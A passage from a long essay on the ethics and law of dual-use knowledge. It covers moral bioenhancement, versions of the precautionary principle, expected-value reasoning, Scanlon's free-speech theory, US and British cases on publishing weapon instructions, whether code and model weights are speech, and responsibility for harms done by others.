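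In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), the British philosopher John Harris called Persson and Savulescu's pessimism close to paranoia. He pointed to people who had saved many lives by stopping an attack, and to vaccines that protect people permanently. Persson and Savulescu answered that such rescues are rare and depend on a threat that somebody else created. They also compared a life to a house of cards, which needs every card to stand and falls if one is removed, and concluded that a killer does more harm than a rescuer does good.

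This last argument conflicts with their own definition of benefit, which is making people better off than they would have been without the action. By that definition, someone who saves a woman from drowning gives her all the years that a murderer would take away. The claim about opportunities is more convincing, and it is enough for their purpose. But it concerns what one person can do, and the smallpox campaign shows that large institutions can do good on the same scale as the harm done by the worst killers, with the main disadvantage that they are slower.

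Persson and Savulescu define Ultimate Harm as making worthwhile life on this planet impossible forever. They think humans became able to cause it around the middle of the twentieth century, and they speculate that technological progress has been bad on balance since then and will be for as long as people cannot handle such power responsibly. In their view, human morality evolved in small groups whose members knew each other and whose actions had only local and immediate effects.

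Persson and Savulescu worry about liberal democracy because voters have the same psychology. After the Cold War, some people hoped that liberal democracy would be the final form of government. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), Persson and Savulescu judge that democracy, as things stand, is more likely to end history by failing. BioEdge's *Are drugs or democracy our bulwark against the apocalypse?* quotes the passage. The disasters they have in mind are war and climate change.

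Their remedy is moral bioenhancement, the use of drugs or genetic treatments to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They don't want to halt science, because only science could find such treatments. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* recounts that they argued in 2008 for making treatment compulsory for everyone, because the people most likely to cause a catastrophe are the least likely to volunteer. Their later work has moved away from this position. By Bostrom's arithmetic, a voluntary programme would fail, since even halving the number of dangerous people achieves little. A compulsory programme would need to reach as many people as his surveillance system would. *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* argues that treating a whole society would threaten political equality among citizens, even if the treatment worked.

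Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, also defended an imaginary computer, the God Machine, which would predict people's decisions and block the atrocious ones. They argued that it would leave people extensive freedom and that preventing harm to victims would justify the freedom it took away. In theory, the machine would apply the harm principle without error, restraining people only when they were about to do something terrible. But someone would have to decide what counts as atrocious, and could later extend the list.

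### Weak and strong precaution

Governments already have a more conventional rule for acting before harm occurs, the precautionary principle. It developed in Sweden and West Germany from the late 1960s, largely because environmentalists were dissatisfied with cost-benefit analysis. In a chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013), the philosopher Steve Clarke notes that the principle has at least 20 versions, some with little in common.

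A weak version of the precautionary principle appears in the Rio Declaration of 1992. When there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, states may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures. This keeps cost-benefit analysis but corrects the mistake of ignoring dangers that science has not fully proved. A stronger version, issued in 1998 after a meeting at Wingspread in the United States, puts the burden of proof on the person who proposes a risky activity, whereas defenders of open knowledge want it to fall on those who propose restrictions.

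The strongest version of the case for restriction in advance does not weigh an activity's benefits against its risks. A European conference on the seas declared in 1994 that if the worst case is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about safety is sufficient to stop an activity.

Clarke argues that this version of the principle forbids everything, including the precaution itself. Suppose a country is running short of energy. The principle rules out nuclear power because it could cause an accident, fossil fuels because they could worsen climate change, and building no new power stations because that could cause social unrest. The same problem arises with dangerous research. A vaccine project might help an attacker, but abandoning it might leave people to die of the disease.

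Defenders reply that the principle should apply only to sufficiently serious dangers. Clarke answers that if the bar is too high, the principle will not cover many of the dangers that worried its supporters, and if it is too low, the contradictions will return. Under uncertainty, nobody knows where to set it. Reserving the principle for worldwide catastrophes does not solve the problem, because a lasting tyranny is also a worldwide catastrophe, so strict precaution would forbid both adopting Bostrom's Panopticon and going without it.

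Clarke suggests that people rarely notice the contradiction because they apply the principle to whichever danger comes to mind most easily. An engineered epidemic comes to mind as easily as hijacking did after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when many Americans drove instead of flying. By one estimate, this led to 350 extra road deaths in the last three months of the year, more than the 266 passengers and crew who died on the four hijacked planes.

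Some ethicists have proposed a version of the precautionary principle for dual-use biology that would require scientists to take precautions whenever there is "serious and credible concern" about a threat to health and security. Clarke objects that this version is too vague to apply. It could be read as merely repeating what cost-benefit analysis already requires, or as forbidding useful research, which leads back to the deadlock.

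### Douglas's alternative

In the same book, Thomas Douglas, who defined the dual-use problem, proposed starting from expected value. A decision-maker lists the possible outcomes of each option, estimates the value and likelihood of each outcome, and chooses the option with the best average result. His example is a scientist who could find out whether a flu virus can be made to spread through the air between people. The finding would have a 50 percent chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives and a 5 percent chance of leading to an attack that kills 100,000.

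| Outcome | Probability | Lives saved or lost | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, no attack | 0.475 | +5,000 | +2,375 |
| Attack, no vaccine | 0.025 | −100,000 | −2,500 |
| Both | 0.025 | −95,000 | −2,375 |
| Neither | 0.475 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | −2,500 |

The research has a negative expected value, while not doing it has an expected value of zero, so the scientist should not do it. Unlike strict precaution, this method includes the vaccine's benefit, and the research would be justified if the chance of an attack were below 2.5 percent.

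The usual excuse that somebody else will make the discovery anyway is weaker here than it seems. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that another team will produce the same finding with the same effects. The scientist's own project then adds only a fifth of the expected harm, but also only a fifth of the expected benefit, so the project still has an expected net loss of 500 lives.

Douglas considers six objections and amends the method where necessary. No single scale can measure lives, privacy and knowledge together, and the probabilities are often guesses, so he treats the total as an imperfect guide. Calculating it also takes a lot of time and effort and is open to bias. He therefore allows simpler everyday rules, such as ignoring the risk of misuse unless it is clear and present, and would judge them by how often they lead to the option with the best expected value. Some philosophers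 think that a scientist's intentions should also count. Others think it is reasonable to avoid a gamble even when its average result is no worse than the safe option's. Douglas would accept either idea given a sound argument, and could then give more weight to the outcomes concerned.

The most serious problem is still that the estimates are guesses. In 1954 American scientists calculated that a hydrogen bomb would explode with the force of 6 million tons of TNT, and were confident that the figure would be between 4 and 8 million. They had overlooked a reaction, so the actual figure was 15 million, and the fallout poisoned people on nearby islands. If physicists could be so wrong about a device they had designed, nobody should put much trust in an estimate of the chance that a stranger will misuse a paper. Douglas replies that alternatives such as expert intuition also rely on estimates but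 leave them unstated, which can make bias harder to notice. In his example, anyone can see that the decision depends on whether the chance of an attack is above 2.5 percent, and can argue about whether it is.

Weak estimates are a reason to prefer reversible decisions. This preference favours temporary, narrow restrictions when the possible harm is very large. It also counts against a permanent surveillance system, because people under constant observation may never be able to remove those who run the system.

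## Are instructions speech or tools?

Even a narrow, temporary restriction on a dangerous method stops somebody from publishing it, and free societies make it harder for governments to restrict speech than most other conduct. The difference is especially large in the United States, where courts uphold an ordinary regulation, such as a rule about who may fit glasses, if lawmakers had any rational basis for it. The First Amendment to the Constitution usually requires much stronger reasons for restricting speech. If instructions count as speech, they may stay legal even when the law bans a device that does the same damage.

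The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *On the Distinction Between Speech and Action* that any principle of free speech must protect speech more than other acts with the same effects, or it would be empty. But he doubted that anyone can draw the line between speech and action in a way that justifies this extra protection. Instructions are a good test of that line because they are made of words but people use them as tools.

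### Scanlon's nerve gas recipe

In "A Theory of Freedom of Expression" (1972), the contractualist T. M. Scanlon imagined an inventor who hates other people and discovers a simple way for anyone to make nerve gas in a kitchen. The law could plainly stop the inventor from handing out samples in spray cans. Scanlon thought it could just as plainly stop him from printing the recipe on handbills or broadcasting it on television. The use of words makes no difference, on this view, because either way the inventor would greatly increase ordinary people's power to kill each other.

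Scanlon distinguished between giving people what they take to be good reasons to act and giving them the means to do what they already wanted to do. The recipe enables a reader who already wants to kill. A pamphlet that persuades people to break a law can also lead to harm, but a reader who weighs its argument and then breaks the law has acted on their own judgment. Scanlon therefore did not conclude that a state may ban speech merely because it leads to harm.

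He protected the giving of reasons with a rule that he called the Millian Principle, after Mill. Under this rule, a government may never justify a legal restriction on expression by pointing to either of two harms:

- People came to hold false beliefs because of the expression.
- People committed harmful acts, and the only connection with the expression is that it led them to think those acts worth performing.

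Scanlon based the principle on the idea that a legitimate government has only the powers that citizens could grant it while still regarding themselves as equal, autonomous and rational. An autonomous person, in his sense, decides for herself what to believe and how to weigh reasons for action. She can let the state punish her for breaking a law, even one she thinks is mistaken. But if she let it decide which arguments about that law she may hear, she could no longer rely on her own judgment about whether to obey. The principle therefore protects speakers only as a consequence of protecting listeners.

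MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Scanlon's "A Theory of Freedom of Expression"* point out that Scanlon's principle rules out certain justifications for restricting expression and does not protect any particular kind of act. A government could suppress an article because it contains a working weapon design, but not because it might turn readers against the weapons programme. Even where the principle does not apply, Scanlon expected governments to weigh the value of expression against other goods before restricting it.

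In a second article, published in 1979, Scanlon decided that the principle was too strong. He could not reconcile it with laws against deceptive advertising or the ban on television advertisements for cigarettes, which exist because of what the advertisements lead people to believe. Scanlon (2011), in *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?*, later called his appeal to autonomy a mistake because it was "implausibly broad". He now asks which interests a restriction would affect, including people's interests in expressing themselves, hearing what others have to say, and living in a society with healthy politics and culture. A government must not suppress political claims because it thinks them false, since that power would threaten people's interest in making up their own minds. Laws against false advertising might not threaten that interest.

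This change does not alter the conclusion about the nerve gas recipe. Nobody needs it to make up their mind about anything important, and everyone has an interest in not being gassed. In *Expression, Tolerance, and Autonomy*, the philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2026), who still defends much of the earlier theory, finds it notable that Scanlon had to word his principle so carefully to exclude the recipe.

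### When one text gives both reasons and means

The recipe is an easy case because almost all it provides is means. A newspaper's map of the weak points in a city's banks is harder. The MIT notes raise a similar problem with someone who tells a robber about one bank's lax security, which both gives him a reason to choose that bank and helps him rob it. The word "only" in the principle offers a partial answer. If the map would improve the chances of a robber who had already decided to rob a bank, it supplies means, so the state may count the robberies it makes possible. Giving him the combination to the safe clearly supplies means too. But the newspaper might have printed the map to shame the banks into buying better locks, and without the details the banks could have denied the weaknesses.

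A scientific paper is even harder to divide, because the method is a large part of the evidence for the finding. Publishing the finding without the method could keep readers from repeating the work, but they would also have to take the scientists' word for the result, which is the kind of dependence that Scanlon's autonomous citizen was supposed to avoid. Withholding the method may still be right when the danger is great enough.

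A general chemistry textbook increases the abilities of everyone who studies it, including a few future poisoners. Because it supplies means, the Millian Principle does not protect it against a ban aimed at those poisoners. Its protection comes from its enormous value and from how few readers misuse it. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, the US government can restrict the chemicals that people use to make drugs or bombs, but the First Amendment seriously limits its power to restrict the textbooks that explain the chemistry.

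The blog's founder, Eugene Volokh, has proposed a rule for what he calls crime-facilitating speech. According to CITP's *Recommended Reading*, a post from a technology policy centre at Princeton, he would allow such speech except in three situations:

- The speaker tells a few people whom they know to be likely to use it for a crime.
- The speech has virtually no lawful uses.
- It facilitates extraordinarily serious harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack.

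This rule protects the textbook and probably the newspaper's map, but not the nerve gas recipe. It could also allow the state to suppress a paper on a deadly virus even if the paper has excellent medical uses, because the exception for extraordinary harm applies even to valuable speech. Someone would still have to decide how much a paper must contribute to an attack before it "facilitates" one, which again raises Feinberg's problem of weighing gravity against probability.

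### The hydrogen bomb and *Hit Man*

American judges faced a case of this kind in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified documents and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. He and his editors wanted to show that secrecy was keeping the public out of decisions about nuclear weapons. The government asked for a prior restraint, a ban imposed before publication, under a law that treats information about nuclear weapon design as restricted even if a private citizen works it out.

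Judge Robert Warren granted a temporary order in March. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building such a bomb takes a large industry, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one faster. He also saw no reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. He reasoned that a mistaken order would seriously infringe freedom of the press, but a mistaken refusal could help bring about a nuclear war.

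The details mattered to Morland because he claimed that the secret was not really secret, and printing it was the most convincing proof. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter from another amateur researcher that contained much of the same information. The government then dropped its case, and the magazine published the article. No appeals court ruled on Warren's order, so it has little authority as a precedent.

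In 1983 Paladin Press published *Hit Man*, which it presented as a manual for contract killers. Ten years later a hired killer who had bought the book murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse in Maryland, and the victims' families sued Paladin. Paladin wanted to win without a trial, so it conceded for the sake of argument that it had intended criminals to use the book and had known that they would.

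The publisher's defence relied on *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that a state may punish people for advocating crime only if they mean to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. A murder ten years after publication is hardly imminent, but the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed the suit to proceed in *Rice v. Paladin* (1997). It held that *Brandenburg* protects advocacy, whereas the families were suing the publisher for helping criminals by detailing "the means of accomplishing the crimes". Paladin settled in 1999 and stopped selling the book.

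Paladin's concession makes the ruling a poor guide to cases against ordinary publishers. The judges acknowledged that the First Amendment might sometimes protect a publisher who merely knew or could foresee that readers might misuse information. A biologist who publishes a worrying result in good faith is in that position.

### The law on teaching bomb-making

In 1999 Congress made it a crime to teach or distribute information about making or using explosives or weapons of mass destruction if the speaker intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence or knows that a particular recipient intends to use it for one.

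Courts had hardly tested the knowledge rule until the government prosecuted Christopher Arthur, who sold military-style training and manuals. An FBI informant told Arthur that federal agents would probably return to the informant's home and that he wanted to be ready. Arthur spent about three hours teaching him how to fortify the house, including with explosives. A jury convicted Arthur, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison, 20 of them for the teaching.

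On appeal, Arthur argued that the law was so broad that it would punish or silence many innocent speakers, not that the Constitution protected his own lesson. In the Fourth Circuit's *United States of America v. Christopher Clark Arthur* (2025), two of the three judges rejected this argument. They reasoned that if Arthur had handed over explosives while knowing of the plan, everyone would agree that he had helped with the crime, and that teaching the man to make them was "functionally no different". Scanlon had compared the recipe and the spray can in the same way.

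The third judge, Roger Gregory, objected that the law punishes speakers for what their listeners intend. In his dissent, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fourth Circuit (2-1) Upholds Ban on Teaching Any Person How to Make* (2025) quotes at length, he imagined a professor who lectures on the physics of combustion after receiving a letter from a would-be attacker who plans to attend. He also imagined a publisher who learns that one reader of its demolition manual has violent plans. Either might say nothing rather than risk prosecution. The majority replied that the law requires knowledge about a specific person at the time of the teaching, so someone who sends a book to ten people commits no crime if one of them later announces a violent plan.

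Gregory's other objection is harder to answer. The majority wrote that the informant could not have carried out his plan without Arthur's lesson, but the Justice Department had reported in 1997 that anyone could easily find detailed bomb-making instructions in books and on the internet. If so, the lesson was helpful but not necessary. That doesn't excuse Arthur, any more than it would excuse a gun dealer who knowingly armed a murderer to show that the murderer could have bought the gun elsewhere. But it does weaken the case for restricting general publication, where the publisher doesn't know that a reader plans a crime and other copies would remain available.

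Five weeks later, three other Fourth Circuit judges decided a case about advocacy, *United States of America v. Ali Al-Timimi* (2026). After the 11 September 2001 attacks, Al-Timimi had urged a group of men in Virginia to join fighters abroad, and several of them went to a training camp in Pakistan. He received a life sentence. The judges ordered an acquittal because he had urged no specific crime at any specific time and had not supplied the means to commit one. He had told the men which acquaintance could connect them with the camp and how to behave if the police stopped them at the airport, but the judges considered this advice too general.

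Together the two decisions follow Scanlon's line between means and reasons quite closely, but they differ on the speaker's state of mind. The judges in Al-Timimi's case wrote that aiding a crime requires an intention to bring it about, while those in Arthur's case accepted knowledge alone. Neither standard would usually cover someone who publishes to the world, because such a person seldom knows of any particular criminal reader. A careful virologist is therefore safe from prosecution under the 1999 law, but so is a version of Scanlon's inventor who prints his recipe out of vanity and doesn't care who uses it, although his handbills would be just as deadly.

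### Weighing instructions in Britain

Scanlon observes that different constitutions can protect the same moral right by different means. European courts rely less on categories. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information, but allows restrictions that are set out in law and "necessary in a democratic society" for purposes such as public safety. Judges ask whether a restriction pursues one of those purposes and is proportionate to it, so they can accept that a bomb manual is expression and still uphold a ban on it.

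Britain has gone much further than the 1999 American law. The Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect or possess, without a reasonable excuse, information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist. Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone planned an attack. In 2009 the country's highest court narrowed the offence to information that by its nature calls for an explanation, so an ordinary street map does not count, even if a terrorist would find it useful. Two years later the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of a man who had sold discs of manuals containing such information, rejecting his defence of free expression.

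This approach could stop the vain inventor, but it also makes honest people explain themselves. In 2008 police held a student at the University of Nottingham for nearly a week over an al-Qaeda manual he had downloaded for his research, then released him without charge. The excuse protected him from conviction but not from arrest, and other students may have avoided similar research as a result.

### Computer code

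Recipes and manuals need a human reader, but a computer can carry out a program without anyone understanding it. American courts first had to deal with this difference in the 1990s, when export rules restricted strong encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption method he had invented, as an academic paper and as source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The State Department refused permission for both.

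Bernstein won in a lower court and then, in 1999, before a panel of the Ninth Circuit. The judges reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas much as mathematicians use equations, and that code does not lose its protection because a machine can also run it. They expressly left open whether the same protection covers object code, the ones and zeros into which a computer translates source code. The decision lost its legal force when the full court agreed to rehear the case, and the dispute ended without a new ruling.

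In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit reached a similar conclusion in the case of a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming, and sent the case back to the lower court. In 2001 the Second Circuit agreed that code for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech, but still upheld an order against distributing it because the order targeted what the code did, not what it expressed.

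The law professor Orin Kerr argued that the reasoning in *Junger* was too broad. Everything conveys information about itself, so if that were enough to make a thing speech, everything would be speech. For example, handing someone a new padlock to take apart may be the best way to explain it, and robbing a bank can be an effective way to teach bank robbery.

### Model weights

*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) uses Kerr's objection against the claim that an AI developer has a constitutional right to publish a model's weights. A programmer can read source code and understand the idea in it. Nobody can do that with a model's billions of weights, which mainly serve to make a computer produce output. Rozenshtein therefore groups weights with object code. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment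 Problem* adds that training produces the weights, so no human writes them.

One reply is that weights are scientific data. Researchers routinely publish the raw output of DNA sequencers, which is also unreadable. Rozenshtein answers that people mainly use weights to run the model, not to learn about the world. That is true of most downloads, though some researchers do study weights to find out how models work. A virus's genetic sequence also has two uses, since scientists study it to understand the virus and a DNA-printing machine can follow it as an instruction. If the main use decides whether something counts as speech or a tool, the answer could depend on who receives it.

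Other arguments concern a model's outputs. Bartholdi (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that the First Amendment protects them because Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source, and because developers make editorial choices when they select training data and set guardrails. The Supreme Court recognised a similar editorial right for social media companies in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Paradis (2024) thinks that laws aimed at language models raise urgent free speech questions. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, argue instead that models have no intentions, so their outputs are not speech and users have no free speech right to receive them.

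Even if Bartholdi is right about outputs, the Constitution may not protect the file that generates them. A printing press is a machine, even though it produces protected books. But banning presses would also restrict books, which is why the legal scholar Peter Salib takes a middle position. He denies that AI outputs are protected speech, but compares them to tools that help people speak or listen, such as loudspeakers. Rules about these tools have to pass some First Amendment review, though a less demanding one.

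The two views differ less in practice than they appear to. Rozenshtein thinks that even if weights are a functional object, a ban could violate the rights of people who want to use the model, just as a government could not ban the sale of a video game. If releasing weights is expression, for instance as a protest against regulation, he thinks the government could still restrict it for an important reason unrelated to suppressing the message, provided that the restriction went no further than necessary. Under either view, a rule requiring developers to test whether their models help with biological weapons would have a good chance of being upheld, while a ban on models that criticise the president would have very little.

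Whether weights count as speech matters most when the law requires permission before release. If they do, the requirement looks like a prior restraint, which American judges accept only in extreme cases such as Warren's; if they don't, it is closer to an ordinary export licence. Rozenshtein plays down the burden on users, because most of them use models through a company's servers and never need the weights. But Hugging Face's engineers did need them to analyse the July 2026 cyberattack.

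## Who answers when someone else does the harm?

Suppose an attacker had crippled a hospital using the same weights that Hugging Face's engineers used. The attacker would plainly be to blame for any deaths, but it is much less clear whether the company that published the weights would share the blame. People argued about the same question with gunsmiths, bartenders and chemists long before anyone published a model. The answer depends on whether a criminal's free choice clears the person who supplied the knowledge or the tool of blame.

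### The case for a shield

In *Causation in the Law*, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré studied how judges and ordinary people trace harms to their causes. *Accountability and Intervening Agency* (Bazargan-Forward, 2016) quotes their finding that the "free, deliberate and informed intervention of a second person" normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility, if the second person meant to cause the harm or recklessly risked it and the two were not acting together. English and American courts accept versions of this rule.

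If a shop sells a rope and the buyer strangles someone with it, the shopkeeper is not responsible. This protection applies only when the person who acted in between made a free, deliberate and informed choice. A robber who forces a clerk at gunpoint to open a safe cannot blame the clerk, and a poisoner cannot blame the waiter who unknowingly carried the cup.

Hart and Honoré defended the rule by arguing that people start chains of events themselves and do not merely pass on the causes that acted on them. The rule also has a practical defence, because without some stopping point, responsibility for a fatal stabbing would extend to the people who sold the knife, made its steel, and taught and raised the killer. Abrams (2023), in *Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation*, explains the stopping point by tracing responsibility backwards from the injury until it reaches people whose conduct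 is enough to absorb all of it.

Scientists have their own version of the shield, which Douglas calls scientific isolationism. It is roughly the view that scientists may decide what to study and publish without morally judging the likely uses of the results. One possible defence is a division of moral labour, in which scientists produce knowledge and other people guard against its misuse, but this is reasonable only if other people actually do so.

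### Two people can both be to blame

Abrams's account works if responsibility is a fixed quantity, so that the more the murderer bears, the less is left for everyone else. But Bazargan-Forward describes an employee who carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight. A vandal takes it for a joyride and damages someone's property. The vandal chose freely, yet if he escapes, the property's owner can fairly ask the employee to pay, because the risk of a joyride is what made leaving the keys careless.

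An American court reached a similar result in *Henningsen v. Markowitz*, which *Proximate Cause Explained* discusses. A shop owner illegally sold an air rifle to a boy, and another child was injured months later, after four other people had played some part. The court still held the owner responsible. The case is weaker evidence against Hart and Honoré than it seems, because a child's choices are rarely as deliberate and informed as their rule requires.

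Risk explains only part of the moral difference between supplier and attacker. If lending a car creates a 50 percent chance of an illegal race, and the race has a 10 percent chance of injuring someone, the lender imposes a 5 percent risk and the driver a 10 percent risk. Publishing to the world can make the supplier's risk the larger one. Suppose 10,000 capable people read a paper, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of using it to kill. Publishing it then carries a risk of about 10 percent, while an attacker whose weapon works one time in twenty imposes a 5 percent risk. Yet hardly anyone would conclude that the attacker behaved better than the publisher.

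Bazargan-Forward therefore looks for a difference that does not depend on risk. The vandal makes the employee contribute unwillingly to the theft of the bulldozer and leaves him owing damages, while the employee does nothing comparable to the vandal. The vandal thus wrongs two people, which is a good reason to make him pay first but does not excuse the employee. This argument assumes that the employee did something wrong, and people dispute whether publishing a paper is wrong in the first place.

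In criminal law, whether a supplier is liable for someone else's crime usually depends on the supplier's state of mind. Ferzan (2013), in *Prevention, Wrongdoing, and the Harm Principle's Breaking Point*, notes that complicity generally requires a purpose to help. Someone who gives out a drug dealer's address, or hands a knife to a fellow prisoner, is not an accomplice merely because they know what will follow. The 1999 American law on teaching bomb-making is stricter because knowledge alone is enough for liability. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), the common law treats someone who helps prepare a robbery as an accessory only if the robbery goes ahead, but someone who encourages the robber is liable even if it does not.

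Recklessness, knowingly taking an unjustified risk, therefore counts for less when another person chooses to do the harm. A man who lets off fireworks beside a dry barn is reckless about the fire, but one who sells fireworks to someone he suspects of wanting to burn the barn is usually in a much better legal position. The American legal scholar Sanford Kadish, whom Bazargan-Forward quotes, thought this contrast was part of "an ingrained view of the world" and admitted that its origin was "a bit mysterious".

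Yet legislators regularly restrict people because of what others might do. Ferzan gives the example of a trained gun owner who lives alone, never has children around, and is still barred from keeping certain guns because a thief might take them. So the same legal system excuses the man who knowingly hands over the knife and restricts a careful owner who has helped nobody do harm.

### When a remote harm is fairly yours

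Andreas von Hirsch took up this problem in *Extending the Harm Principle* (1996), an essay on what he called remote harms, which follow from a person's conduct only if someone, often a stranger, makes a further choice. He and A. P. Simester developed an answer in *Crimes, Harms, and Wrongs* (2011), the book that Ferzan reviews.

They begin by weighing harms against liberty much as Feinberg does, and add that a ban must not violate privacy or free expression. They think this is not enough for remote harms, because if liberty is only one weight in the balance, a large enough harm can justify punishing people who have nothing to do with the crime. So they also ask whether the harm can fairly be imputed to the person, meaning whether it is that person's business.

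Under their test of "normative involvement", people are involved in a crime if they urge it, advise on it or assist with it, but not if they merely do something that others might copy. *The Moral Limits of Criminalizing Remote Harms* applies similar reasoning to begging, which Giuliani cracked down on because he thought disorder led to serious crime. Even if he was right, a beggar who sits quietly on the pavement is not involved in the burglaries that follow.

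Simester and von Hirsch judge the supplier of a product by the product's core function. Cars have legitimate uses, so a dealer is not implicated in a customer's hit-and-run. A military flamethrower has no legitimate use for a civilian, so selling one to a civilian amounts to endorsing what the buyer will do with it. In borderline cases, they would also require that the supplier intend a criminal use.

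The core-function test would protect most scientists and most developers of general-purpose AI models, whose core functions are clearly legitimate. It would not protect someone who retrained a model specifically to design weapons. But the test ignores scale. A product with a million good uses and one catastrophic use would pass as easily as a car, even if the catastrophe outweighed all the good uses combined. Ferzan also thinks the test is too narrow an account of when one person may be responsible for what another does.

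A government may not need to settle this before it acts. Duff and Marshall (2015), in *'Abstract Endangerment', Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, separate criminalising conduct because it is harmful from criminalising it because a rule will prevent harm. Speed limits are the second kind, since they catch some drivers who endanger nobody. A state could likewise require virologists to hold a licence without accusing any of them of complicity in murder. A virologist who ignored the rule would answer for the breach, not for an attacker's killings. Ferzan doubts that punishing the breach is always fair, citing a driver who runs a red light at noon with nobody in sight. Rules that catch harmless conduct therefore need light penalties, or exceptions for people who can show that they were safe.

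### Harm that the scientist foresees but does not intend

Most scientists who publish dangerous results hope that nobody will misuse them. Many moral philosophers think it matters whether a person aims at a harm or only foresees it, and the doctrine of double effect turns this idea into a rule. It goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who held that no private person may kill intentionally, and yet allowed people to defend themselves with force that they know may kill. In its traditional form, someone may cause a bad effect that it would be wrong to intend if four conditions hold:

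- The act itself is good, or at least neutral.
- The person does not intend the bad effect.
- The good effect comes from the act and not from the bad effect.
- The good effect is important enough to make up for the bad one.

The philosopher Suzanne Uniacke explains the doctrine of double effect in Rappert and Selgelid's collection with the example of a driver whose brakes fail on a hill, with several children on a crossing ahead. The driver may swerve, even though the car will probably hit a pedestrian at the kerb, because the pedestrian's injury plays no part in saving the children. This reasoning would not justify grabbing the pedestrian to use as a human shield.

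Uniacke argues that dual use is not a straightforward case of double effect, although some writers treat it as one and the encyclopaedia entry *Double Effect and Dual Use* explains it in those terms. In typical cases of double effect, the bad effect is nearly certain and follows directly from the act, whereas the chance that someone will misuse research is unknown, and the harm depends on another person's decision. Her closest example to dual use is a bartender who takes the job knowing that, despite all due care, some customer will one day drive home drunk and perhaps kill someone.

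Uniacke thinks the bartender must answer for that death in one sense. People who supply the means or opportunity for wrongdoing they could reasonably foresee have to take it into account and be ready to justify what they did. They also have a stronger duty than a bystander to try to prevent it. The bartender isn't a killer, but can't claim that the customer's driving was none of the bartender's concern. The InterAcademy Panel, a network of national science academies, asked something similar of researchers in 2005. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, the panel said in its statement that a scientist's good conscience "does not justify ignoring the possible misuse" of the work.

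Almost no researcher intends an attack, so the doctrine's condition about intention hardly separates careful scientists from careless ones. Even the inventor who prints a nerve gas recipe out of vanity meets it. He fails the last condition, because satisfying his vanity cannot make up for mass poisoning. But applying that condition requires the same weighing of unknown probabilities that Feinberg left to legislators.

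There is also no agreed way to decide how much less a death counts when someone else would cause it. In Douglas's flu experiment, a vaccine is expected to save 2,500 lives and an attack is expected to kill 5,000 people. In the same collection, he considers the suggestion that the scientist, as at most an accomplice, may discount the deaths. The experiment may then go ahead only if each death counts for less than half as much as a life saved. Nobody has a principled reason for choosing a particular fraction, and the deaths would be just as bad for the victims whoever caused them.

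The duty to prevent misuse is vague too. Just as a driver who swerves can sound the horn, a scientist can warn the authorities, leave out details or share them only with people who need them, but each precaution has a drawback. Uniacke also stresses that the doctrine identifies only what is permissible, so a scientist who is permitted to publish might still do better not to.

### No means to harm

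Seumas Miller, another philosopher in the collection, focuses on the supplier. His No Means to Harm principle holds that people should not foreseeably provide others with the means to intentionally do great harm, even if the suppliers don't want the harm to happen. The principle assumes that the means could do great harm and that the recipients will use them to do it if they get the chance. It has exceptions, such as a government arming its police.

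Miller then asks who has to follow it. Scientists usually work together, building on each other's results, repeating each other's experiments and aiming at knowledge that none of them could reach separately. He concludes that they are jointly responsible for the foreseeable consequences of their work as well as for their discoveries. If five men each stab a sixth man once and he dies, all five are fully responsible, although no single wound was necessary or sufficient to kill him. But someone who makes a tiny contribution to an enormous project, like one of the many scientists on the Human Genome Project, may bear only a small share of the responsibility.

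Miller (2018), in *Dual Use Science and Technology, Ethics and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, argues that an attacker's choice reduces the scientists' responsibility but does not necessarily remove it. Scientists may have none for an outcome that is improbable, far in the future and dependent on many other people's acts. Their fault is often a failure to take joint precautions, not the attack itself. Miller therefore argues that they have a moral duty to cooperate in reducing the risks, even where the law does not require it. The measures he lists include licensing, training and security checks on laboratory staff.

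The principle is easy to apply when a chemist sells to a known terrorist. It is much harder to apply when a chemist publishes, because nobody knows whether any reader will do great harm if given the chance. If the principle applies only when the supplier knows that someone will, it covers almost no open publication, but if the mere possibility is enough, it covers chemistry textbooks. Miller accepts that applying the principle takes judgment, mainly because future harms are uncertain, but this does not resolve the hardest cases.

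Shared responsibility can also leave nobody in particular responsible for acting. In *When Intent Isn't Enough*, the bioethicist Williams-Jones observes that no single actor can oversee how knowledge is used once it moves into new settings. He suggests asking who could notice a risk at each stage and whether they could act on it. A laboratory head can change an experiment and a funder can refuse to pay for it, but a junior researcher may notice the danger first and have no power to stop the work. It would therefore be unfair to blame all three equally.

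### "If I don't, someone else will"

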